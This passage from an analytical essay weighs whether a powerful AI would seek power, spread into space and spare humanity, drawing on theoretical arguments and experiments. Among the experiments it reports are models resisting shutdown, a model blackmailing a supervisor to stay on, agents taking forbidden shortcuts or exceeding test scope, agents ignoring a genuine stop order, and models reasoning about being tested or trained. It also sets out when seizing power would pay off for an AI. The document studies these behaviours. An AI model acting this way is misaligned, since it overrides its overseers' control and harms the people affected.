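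Thorstad has two further objections to Turner and colleagues. One is that avoiding shutdown explains how an AI might defend a harmful plan, but not why it would have one. The natural reply is that even an AI with a harmless task would come into conflict with people who wanted to switch it off. Thorstad accepts that this could lead to catastrophe if the AI concluded that disempowering humanity was the only way to stay on, but he sees no proof that it would.

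His other objection is that permuted goals may not be realistic alternatives. Suppose a man puts a value of 1 on helping an old woman cross the street and −100 on robbing her. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but his upbringing and ability to learn pushed him towards the values he has, so he didn't avoid the swapped set merely by luck. Training might do the same for an AI. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that designers try to choose good rewards, but thought this might be difficult. Krakovna and Kramar's approach answers part of the objection because it leaves out goals that don't fit the training, but it doesn't show how often real training produces a dangerous goal.

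Thorstad's objections are stronger against an AI takeover than against later expansion into space. Nobody owns an uninhabited star, and taking it hurts nobody, unlike robbing a bank. An AI with many of Thorstad's scruples could refuse to disempower humanity and still be willing to settle an empty galaxy.

### When power predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) partly defends the convergence argument against Thorstad. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and assigns utilities to outcomes at random, so that no outcome is more likely than any other to be one it likes. He is sceptical of arguments that every highly capable system must maximise expected utility, but he assumes it because the assumption is standard.

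In Tarsney's framework, a powerful agent can choose from many lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, such as a 70% chance of one outcome and a 30% chance of another. If one position offers every lottery that a second position does, plus some others, a random agent is more likely to choose the first, because it can't do worse there and might do better.

Tarsney also proves a stronger result. If one position lets an agent take any lottery available from another position and shift a little more probability towards any outcome it likes, the agent is certain to choose the first, more powerful position, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. More money, energy or computing power might give an agent roughly this advantage, though Tarsney says that treating resources as useful for every possible goal is a considerable idealisation.

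#### When power has no clear ranking

Real choices usually open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that without knowing more about an agent's goals, nobody can always say which of two positions it is more likely to choose. With four possible outcomes, his example works like this:

| What the agent can do | Chance of a good result if three outcomes are good | Chance of a good result if only one is good |
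|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely | 100% | 33% |
| Raise one outcome to 50%, leaving the others at 17% each | 83% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please wants to rule out the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants to make the one good outcome more likely. The position either agent picks could reasonably be called the more powerful one.

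#### Absolute power

The ranking problem disappears if an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. So Tarsney expects the convergence argument to predict behaviour much better for an AI with a good chance of such power than for one among many rivals of similar strength.

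Even then, an AI would have to weigh the risk. Suppose it gives its favourite outcome a value of 1 and its least favourite a value of 0. If it cooperates with humans, it expects a result worth *q*. If it tries to seize power, it gets 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. It should try only if *p* is greater than *q*. An AI that expects 0.5 from cooperating would need a better than even chance of success, while one that expects 0.999 would need a chance above 99.9%.

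After a takeover, expansion into space would face no human opposition, so the risk might be very low. Tarsney's result therefore supports expansion best for an AI that already controls Earth. But expansion must still be able to affect something the AI cares about, which it couldn't if the AI already had complete control over everything that matters to its goals.

We also can't infer from random goals how likely a real AI is to be dangerous, and Tarsney doesn't claim that we can. He remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He leaves open whether alignment will be hard, and whether an AI might have an aversion to seeking power that outweighs the benefits.

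One agent can have power without leaving others with less. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so accommodating that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when people want different things and won't give way.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reaches a less alarming conclusion than Tarsney. He finds that random desires favour choices that leave less to chance and that keep the agent's desires the same, but he does not think the argument supports power-seeking in general. According to Thorstad, Gallow points out that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. An AI with nearly absolute power could avoid that loss by keeping humans around, though it might dictate the conditions they live under.

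### Which goals call for expansion

#### Goals with no upper limit

The paperclip maximiser has the strongest reason to expand. For it, the conditions of the region model hold until the next probe would use more resources than it could bring back. The same is true of any AI whose goal is to maximise something physical, including happiness or scientific knowledge.

Other open-ended goals discourage taking resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. It also describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one might destroy itself to let the stronger one take control. These goals are unusual, but they show that an agent can pursue a goal without limit and still have no use for the resources of another galaxy.

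#### Goals with diminishing returns

Some agents would always prefer more resources but care less and less about each addition. Suppose an AI's utility is

*R*/(*R* + 1)

where *R* is the power it controls, measured in multiples of the sunlight that reaches Earth. With Earth's sunlight alone, its utility is 0.5. With the whole output of the Sun, *R* is about 2 billion, and its utility is within half a billionth of the maximum. All the other stars in the universe could add no more than that.

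This AI would still expand if doing so required no resources and carried no risk. But it would stay at home if sending out probes gave it more than about a one in 2 billion chance of losing everything. For example, probes whose goals changed during the journey might return as rivals. Bostrom similarly noted that a dominant AI unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it.

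An AI that kept all its machines in the solar system would also face risks. The Sun will eventually stop shining, and a single disaster could destroy everything the AI has. The AI would weigh these risks against those of spreading, and a few well-controlled outposts might be safer than either staying put or spreading without limit.

#### Goals that an AI could complete

Bostrom argued that even an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips might have a reason to leave its factory. After making them, it could not be completely certain that it had made 32 and that each one met the specifications, so it could use more resources to keep checking. Each check would help less than the last, but the AI would never stop if it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside.

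In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could spend extra energy making sure the car was red and building defences to keep anyone from painting it blue. They expect a real AI to have many goals. Most might be easy to satisfy, as the human need for oxygen is, but one goal that could always use more resources would be enough to make the AI want the rest of the universe.

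The weak point in the checking argument is its condition that checking has no downside. Suppose the AI starts with a 1% doubt about its paperclips, and each check halves the doubt. If each check loses a billionth of the value of success, the AI stops after 23 checks. The loss could come from wear on its machines, a small dislike of waste, or the chance that a robot accidentally bends a paperclip.

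It's also unclear what an AI would gain from another star, because past some point its remaining doubts may be ones that no amount of matter can reduce. For example, it might doubt its own memory or suspect that it has the wrong definition of a paperclip, and more computers built to the same design would share the same flaw.

Defence is a better reason to expand, because a distant enemy could in principle arrive with the resources of many stars. But an AI would still have to consider whether expanding would make a conflict more likely.

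Builders could also give an AI a different decision rule. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed agents that "satisfice", or accept any plan that is good enough. An AI told to be 99% sure of having 32 paperclips could stop once it was that sure. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that this might not make it safe, because the rule would also accept other plans, such as building a second, more ambitious AI to make the paperclips.

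The claim that one insatiable goal is enough holds if the AI adds its goals together and nothing counts against expansion. But a messy collection of goals might include some that count against it, such as a wish to leave certain places undisturbed. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to expect that complicated goals will rarely all be satisfied at once, but they do not show that the unsatisfied ones will usually require more matter.

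Life on Earth may not be much safer if an AI's goals can be satisfied with limited resources. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that needed only a few solar systems would still start with ours. Only an AI whose needs were small compared with Earth would be likely to leave most of the planet alone by default.

#### Impatient goals

Bostrom argued that an AI would keep expanding even if it cared much more about the near future than about the distant future. A constant yearly discount shrinks the value of stars far faster than the number within reach grows. But if the AI launches a probe 100 million years from now, the resources it uses and most of the benefits it gets lie equally far in the future, so the discount shrinks the value of both by the same factor.

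His argument holds only up to a constant factor, however, because the AI spends resources on a probe at launch and benefits only when it arrives. If the AI values a benefit a fraction *d* less for each year of delay, and the trip takes *T* years, the probe must yield more than 1/(1 − *d*)^*T* times the resources spent on it to be worth launching.

| Value lost per year of delay | Return needed for a 50-year trip | For a 1,000-year trip | For a 1-million-year trip |
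|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 194 times the cost | 6 × 10⁴⁵ times | A number with over 45,000 digits |
| 1% | 1.7 times | 23,000 times | A number with over 4,000 digits |
| 0.1% | 1.05 times | 2.7 times | A number with over 400 digits |

A 50-year trip to another star would be worthwhile even for a very impatient AI, because a star gives off as much energy in about a millionth of a second as a fast probe carries. Machines that settled there could make the same decision about the next star, so an impatient AI with fast probes could spread through much of the Milky Way in short hops.

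An AI that discounts the future by even 0.1% a year would probably not reach other large galaxies, which are typically millions of light-years apart. At that rate, the energy of every star in the reachable universe would not justify a million-year trip. Expansion between galaxies requires an AI that is almost perfectly patient or that values the distant future for its own sake.

Impatience would not make an AI safer for Earth, because the more impatient an AI is, the more it would lose by delaying to protect the planet. An impatient AI might stop at the edge of the galaxy and still destroy Earth.

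#### Goals confined to Earth or to the machine itself

Some AI systems might have goals that depend only on what happens in one place. Omohundro's chess robot could be one of them if its builders defined its goal badly. For example, if its goal were to maximise a count of its wins stored in its internal memory, it could stop playing chess and increase the count directly.

Such an AI would still need matter and energy, because a larger number takes more memory to store. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* compares this with human mining. People have no natural desire to be deep underground, but they dig enormous pits to get metal for the things they want. In the same way, an AI that cared only about its own computers could still launch probes to collect materials for them.

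How far an AI with goals confined to Earth would expand depends on what it could bring back to Earth. Shipping material from a nearby asteroid might be worthwhile, but shipping it from another galaxy almost certainly would not be. Such an AI would therefore have reasons to use the solar system, and perhaps to guard nearby stars, but much less reason to settle galaxies that could never send a signal back.

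A narrow goal could still lead an AI beyond the solar system if the AI is patient enough and the goal has no end date. For example, an AI that wanted to keep one factory running for as long as possible would have to deal with a brightening Sun in about a billion years and a dying one several billion years later. It could move the factory or bring in fuel from other stars.

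## Experiments: whether present AI systems seek resources or disregard other life

Researchers cannot examine the goals of a superintelligence because nobody has built one, so they test existing AI systems. Most tests use large language models, which learn to predict text before companies train them further to answer questions and do tasks. A language model with access to a computer's tools can work as an "agent" that runs programs and changes files. Researchers give the agent a job and watch whether it takes resources it has no right to, resists being switched off or ignores harm to others.

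### Taking resources to finish a job

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks that an office might give an AI assistant. Each task had an approved method and a shortcut, which was usually against the rules. In one task, the model had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It could ask for more money or take credits from another team without permission.

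The researchers varied the conditions and ran every combination three times with each model, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The table shows six of the eight conditions, each with 210 runs.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved method available | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
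| Shortcut forbidden, approved method blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |

The last two rows fit the theory of instrumental convergence, because agents took the shortcut much more often when it helped them. Blocking the approved method had a large effect, but telling agents that success was critical had none.

Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in which a model took the shortcut, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the cloud budget ran short and the approved method failed, GPT-5.5 reported the problem and left the task unfinished. A capable agent can therefore follow a rule even if that means not finishing its task, at least when little is at stake.

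Agents trying too hard to finish the job can explain most of the 86 cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed on review that 83 were shortcuts taken to complete the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the approved method first. They found no direct evidence of planning against the users' interests. But the argument for instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such planning, since Omohundro's chess robot breaks into other computers only because doing so helps it play better chess.

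In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for a broader range of behaviour. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them ten maintenance tasks in a row. An agent counted as seeking power if it gathered resources, avoided oversight or resisted being stopped beyond what the task required. Another AI model read the records of all 2,800 tasks and flagged 51. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. When the researchers openly told a model to seek power, the AI judge flagged every run, so it could at least recognise obvious cases.

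Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, 5.6%, but much of this looked like confusion. It had access to a list of upcoming tasks and would start on the next one before anyone had assigned it, guessing what it involved from the title. Doing unrequested work by mistake can cause damage, but it isn't gathering power to reach a goal.

### Resisting shutdown

In the best-known shutdown experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to switch them off. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

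The results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%. *Existential Indifference* (2026), which says the study included more than 100,000 trials, mentions resistance rates of up to 97% even when models were explicitly told not to interfere.

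Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, by carrying on and asking for the next problem, and resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that a more capable system would replace the model, which would be strange if the models were trying to survive. More likely, the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let the script run, and often followed the first.

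Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave Claude 4 fictional company emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown. The obvious alternative explanation is that the model was role-playing, since the emails contain the elements of a blackmail plot and language models have learned from a great deal of fiction. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that behaviour in this experiment changed when the researchers varied how aware the models were of being tested.

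In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), language models controlled characters in a simulated world where they had to find energy to stay alive. They always obeyed an order to fetch treasure when the route had no poison, but obedience fell to 33% when the route led through deadly poison. The refusals may again be role-play, because characters in human stories avoid poison too. Another possible reason for refusing is that a character killed by the poison could not complete the task.

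The *SysAdmin* agents had a more practical reason to resist. Azarm and colleagues sometimes interrupted them with a security alert that ordered them to stop and included a code they had received at the start. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60 to 70%. Both thought the alert might be fake. Claude objected that it had arrived as an ordinary user message, although the researchers could not send Claude a system message mid-task. Such suspicion is useful against fraud, but here it led the agents to ignore a genuine order.

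In half of the conditions, Azarm and colleagues also warned the agents that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests. The warning alone did not increase power-seeking, which the AI judge flagged in 1% of tasks with the warning and 2% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the warning, mainly by doing more of the work. It went back to repair tasks it had failed and openly gave the 70% threshold as its reason.

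### Whether training increases the tendency

Language models first learn mostly by imitation. Companies then often use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. This pushes the model towards getting results, so it might also teach the model to pursue resources and survival as means to them. The 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* introduced 76 written tasks to investigate this.

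*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training, on the same 76 tasks. The last stage of training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed signs of an instrumental goal such as avoiding shutdown.

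The model gave such answers 25% of the time after learning from examples, and 38% of the time after learning from comparisons between better and worse answers. The share peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 36% before the comparison and reinforcement learning stages to 22% after them.

The peak is doubtful because a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at that point, hardly better than chance. The drop between the first and last versions is more convincing, because 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental answers and only 3 started to.

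The overall percentages partly reflect how the tasks are worded. One task asks the model how it would deal with climate sceptics who plan to attend a conference, and invites it to include steps that people might not notice. A model that simply follows these instructions will score badly. Alparslan and colleagues found that harmful wording and other features of the prompts explained about 15% of the variation in scores, and that adjusting for harmful wording did not change the final drop. They also note that the model may have become less likely to write about such goals without any change in its underlying tendencies.

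So reinforcement learning does not always make a model talk more about power. But training on maths problems gives a model little reward for acquiring resources, while training it to run a business for years could reward this much more directly.

### Paying to spare an animal

An AI that gave living things even a little weight might spare them if doing so took few enough resources. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would give up a little fuel to spare animals. In a computer game, a model drives two tractors across a pasture to collect corn. When an animal blocks the way, the tractor stops, and the model can either drive over the animal, which uses no extra fuel, or go around it. Going around usually takes 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200, and no tractor ever ran out.

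Each model played 30 rounds with instructions that the team would be scored on crops, teamwork and "morality". The instructions didn't define morality or mention animals. The researchers then repeated the rounds without the morality criterion. The table gives the share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal.

| Model | With the moral criterion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
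| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

A ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8% of animals with the moral criterion, but a fault in its settings made its other result hard to compare. Every model avoided almost all the rocks, which damaged the tractor, so confusion about the controls doesn't explain the animal deaths. GPT-5.6 Terra killed only three animals in 712 encounters and still harvested the most corn from its own field.

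The models may have spared animals because the instructions implied that doing so would earn points. When Brazilek and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 that their treatment of animals would count, each drove over fewer than 1% of the animals. Likewise, a model told only about crops and teamwork may treat everything else as irrelevant to the game. No real animal was in danger, although the models were instructed to act as if the consequences were real. DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes described the task as a game but still spared nearly every animal when its instructions mentioned morality.

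Small changes in wording also had large effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over 39% of animals when the prompt included four lines about how the tractor moves, and about 4% without them. Replacing the lines with filler text of the same length did not bring the rate back up. A tendency that changes this easily is a poor basis for predicting what a much more powerful system would do.

Some models drove over more animals when avoiding them used more fuel. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when the detour used 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it used 8. But some models drove over animals even when the detour used no fuel, so keeping the fuel use low is not enough by itself to protect living things.

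All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. They drove over boars more often than pigs, for example. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property, though some of the wild species could also count as pests. If future systems valued animals mainly as property, they would give wild nature little protection.

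A model's statements about animals do not reliably predict how it will treat them. Brazilek and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jotautaitė and colleagues in which models tended to justify harm to farmed animals but not to others, the reverse of the pattern in the *HarvestBench* pasture. Four of the *HarvestBench* models had also been tested as travel agents, to see whether they avoid booking entertainment that is cruel to animals when nobody has mentioned animals. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the four on that test and worst on the tractor task.

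This is also a reason for caution about *Utility Engineering* (2025), which infers models' values from the preferences they state. *Utility Engineering* gives a model many choices between outcomes and checks whether the answers fit a single set of utilities. More capable models gave more consistent answers, which makes them look somewhat more like the agents in the theory. But consistent answers don't show that a model would act on them, and an agent can be perfectly consistent without wanting ever more matter and energy.

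### Tests that an AI may recognise

An AI that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. When Brazilek and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 that its shift was an evaluation, without mentioning animals, the share of animals it drove over fell from 19% to 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no clear change. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 of 1,680 transcripts in which an agent clearly wrote that it might be in a test, and the agent took the shortcut in one of those 11. Agents may also have recognised the test without writing it down.

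In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe a related pattern they noticed at the safety organisation Apollo Research. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that training might reinforce its actions and so change how later models behaved. It sometimes considered this when deciding how to act. An agent trying to protect its goals from change would need this kind of reasoning.

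GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way, by behaving well during training. Their best guess is that GLM-5.3's behavior had a less sinister cause, a habit of working out how its answers would be graded, which grew during reinforcement learning.

Companies face the same difficulty when they judge their own systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment in the company's models is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

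In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They had much less confidence in the models' goals, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it removed nothing.

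This reassurance doesn't extend to a superintelligence, which by definition would not have the same limits. Even present systems can do harm outside a simulation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a British government cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had given it internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. It had been told to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, so this may be another case of an agent pushing too hard to complete its task.

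### Systems that could take over a planet

No experiment has tested an AI system that could take control of a planet or leave one. The agents in these studies could only take actions such as moving cloud credits or driving over a simulated pig. Thorstad similarly points out that no model in the shutdown experiment could have caused significant harm by staying on.

This gap makes good behaviour hard to interpret. Tarsney's analysis implies that a weak agent with dangerous goals would often cooperate, as a weak agent with safe goals would, because an attempt to seize power would probably fail. Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret, since an agent that breaks a budget rule to keep a website running might still refuse to hurt anyone.

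Low rates of bad behaviour could still matter if people use AI agents on a huge scale. If tasks are independent, an agent with the 1.4% rate found in *SysAdmin* has about an even chance of seeking power at least once in 50 tasks. Most such actions would be minor, and they would add up to a takeover only if many served the same aim. *SysAdmin* could not reveal a plan that took weeks to develop, because its agents had at most 25 turns for each of their ten tasks. Azarm and colleagues recommend tests that last for days or weeks.

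The animal experiments are limited in a different way. In *HarvestBench*, people could save most of the animals by adding a line about morality to the AI's instructions. An AI that had taken over would no longer have to follow instructions, so the fate of other species would depend on the values it had acquired in training. The game also used familiar animals that people often write about, and an AI that spared a rabbit might still disregard microbes on another planet.

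None of these experiments measured whether a model's goals have an upper limit, or whether it would give up something now for a benefit thousands of years later. Those traits matter most for expansion into space. A model could take every forbidden shortcut in an office task without having any use for other stars, or follow every rule and still settle the galaxy once it had the means.

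## Precedent and judgement: whether a dominant AI would spare humans and other life

An AI that had taken over would probably lose very little by sparing humanity. Keeping people alive might delay its expansion by a few weeks, and leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about half a billionth of the Sun's output. Researchers disagree about whether this small loss makes human survival likely. No experiment has tested a system that could take over a planet, so both sides argue from what they expect AI systems to value and from how humans have treated weaker species.

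### Why even a small loss might be too much

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and all other sentient life. People often suggest to him that such an AI could mine asteroids and leave Earth alone. He replies that it can take both the asteroids and Earth, as in the region model he built with Benson-Tilsen.

Some people answer Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77 by saying that billionaires do give money away. In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about humanity's likely future under AI, one reader mentions that Jeff Bezos recovered Apollo 11 rocket engines from the sea floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. Yudkowsky replies that generosity in general doesn't make any particular gift likely. Arnault could make only about 2.2 billion purchases of $77 each before running out of money,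 and there are far more things than that to buy. But humanity would hardly be a random candidate for an AI's generosity, since it would have built the AI and written most of what the AI learned from.

People who hope to trade with a superintelligence often appeal to the law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Making everything at home takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 extra buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

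The example assumes that Sylvania keeps its land, but Freedonia might gain far more than an hour by seizing the land and using it. Trade protects the weaker side only if its work is worth more to the stronger side than the resources that keep it alive. Yudkowsky sees no reason to think humans could do more with Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could turn the atoms in human bodies into a better trading partner.

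Soares also argues that, apart from any competition over resources, people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks an AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them forever. A commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that running them would take little energy compared with the person's own body. This reply holds for an AI with a large robot industry, but one that had only just seized power and still had few robots might not be able to supply the guards.

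None of this would matter much if superintelligences wanted very little. Yudkowsky expects at least one to want a lot, because companies keep replacing unambitious systems. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect AI systems that work hard on difficult problems, but a weaker reason to expect them to want other galaxies, because customers aren't paying for AI with that goal.

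### How little concern might be enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, agrees that an AI with no concern for humans could kill them for resources, but he doubts that AI systems will have no concern at all. He guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humanity. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI with equally messy values might spend as much on keeping humans alive. By the same reasoning, a slight wish to be rid of humans could also outweigh such a small gain or loss.

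Soares thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds work. A very different mind would differ in those details and probably end up with something people would not recognise as kindness.

Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same details. Humans are at least slightly kind to weaker species, even though evolution was not directed at that result. If many separate accidents each make a mind kinder, a different set of accidents could do the same to AI systems. Companies also train these systems on human writing and reward them for being considerate.

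Humans are the only dominant, intelligent species anyone has observed. This one example makes it hard to believe that a little kindness is a one-in-a-trillion accident, but it is too little evidence to determine whether the chance of an AI having it is 10% or 85%.

Even a kind AI might not leave people as they are. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people protect the parts of nature they like, so pandas have more defenders than giant earwigs. Many people would also change the screwworm fly if they could, because its larvae eat living animals from the inside. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might breed people who never felt lonely or who had no music.

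Christiano considers this unlikely, because someone who wants to help others usually notices when they hate the help and tries something else. The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep humans alive and distort them instead of killing them.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a gentler outcome, in which humanity survives and lives well but gets almost none of the universe. It compares humans to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them was completely safe and took almost no resources. An AI that had picked up this attitude from human writing might treat humanity the same way.

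### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives numerical estimates for this argument. For all of them, he assumes that misaligned AI has already taken over, and he calls the subject very speculative.

1. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motivation to keep humans alive, either because it cares or because someone else would reward it.
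2. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motivation wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI is in a hurry. Humans would then survive the AI's industrial expansion in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of cases.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motivation, one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. This would overcome most obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. The result is 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%.
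4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which helps a little more. He concludes that industrial expansion would kill a large share of people in about 25% of cases, including 15% in which it killed everyone.
5. He adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AI actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition.
6. If industry has not killed everyone, the takeover itself has a 5% chance of doing so. On average it kills about a quarter of humanity.

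If the three causes of extinction are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

Greenblatt gives about 25%. He expects about 35% of people to die in the other 75% of cases, so the expected share of humanity killed is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%

or roughly half.

These figures depend on his definitions. He counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover. The figures would be higher if he counted every copying of a mind into a computer as a death, even with the person's consent.

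#### Changing one input

The 15% chance that industry kills everyone equals the chance that the AI has no motivation to spare humans, which fits Greenblatt's view that an AI without that motivation would kill everyone. If we assume the two chances are always equal, we can change one number and leave the rest unchanged.

| Changed input | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
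| None | 22% | 50% |
| Chance of some motivation is 95% | 13% | 44% |
| Chance of some motivation is 50% | 54% | 70% |
| Chance of some motivation is 12.5% | 89% | 93% |
| Takeover itself has a 30% chance of killing everyone | 43% | 63% |

The first input matters most. In a later discussion, Greenblatt estimated a roughly 50% chance that an AI would be slightly kind for its own reasons and attributed the rest of his 85% to trade. Someone who accepted his other numbers but thought trade would fail would expect extinction in about half of takeovers.

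The 12.5% row represents a reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes and put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader attributed most of that to possible trade with aliens, and only about 1% to values the AI learned in training. The reader argued that an AI would care about living humans only if much of the work on alignment had succeeded, in which case it probably wouldn't have taken over. This objection is serious because a takeover is itself evidence that training went badly. But training might fail to make an AI take orders from people and still succeed in making it not want them dead.

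#### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin, who also responded to Greenblatt, expects fewer outcomes in the middle. He gives these probabilities without assuming a takeover:

- 63% that superintelligence kills less than 1% of humanity;
- 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%;
- 29% that it kills everyone, or leaves only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo.

If AI takes over, he expects about 89% of people to die. That figure fits if the last two outcomes count as takeovers and half of humanity dies in the middle one, since (29 + 4)/37 ≈ 89%.

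Levin's main argument is that people would fight back. If they saw that the oceans were going to boil, they would attack the AI with every means they had. The AI would then either be defeated or destroy their ability to resist. Hospitals, power grids and armies can limit deaths for a while, but deaths may rise very quickly once those defences fail. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, although about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

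The comparison best fits an AI that is only slightly stronger than humanity. One with overwhelming power could disarm people without killing them and move them into shelters before the oceans got hot. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would reason so carefully. Current AI systems that defy people often seem confused, and a confused superintelligence might kill everyone even if sparing them would serve its goals better.

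#### What the numbers can support

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplements, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger's figure does not assume a takeover, so it isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's. Two people who agree on the chance of extinction can still disagree widely about the chance of an AI takeover. Assuming extinction has no other cause, a 10% chance of it implies a 40% chance of takeover if a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction, and about an 11% chance if 89% do.

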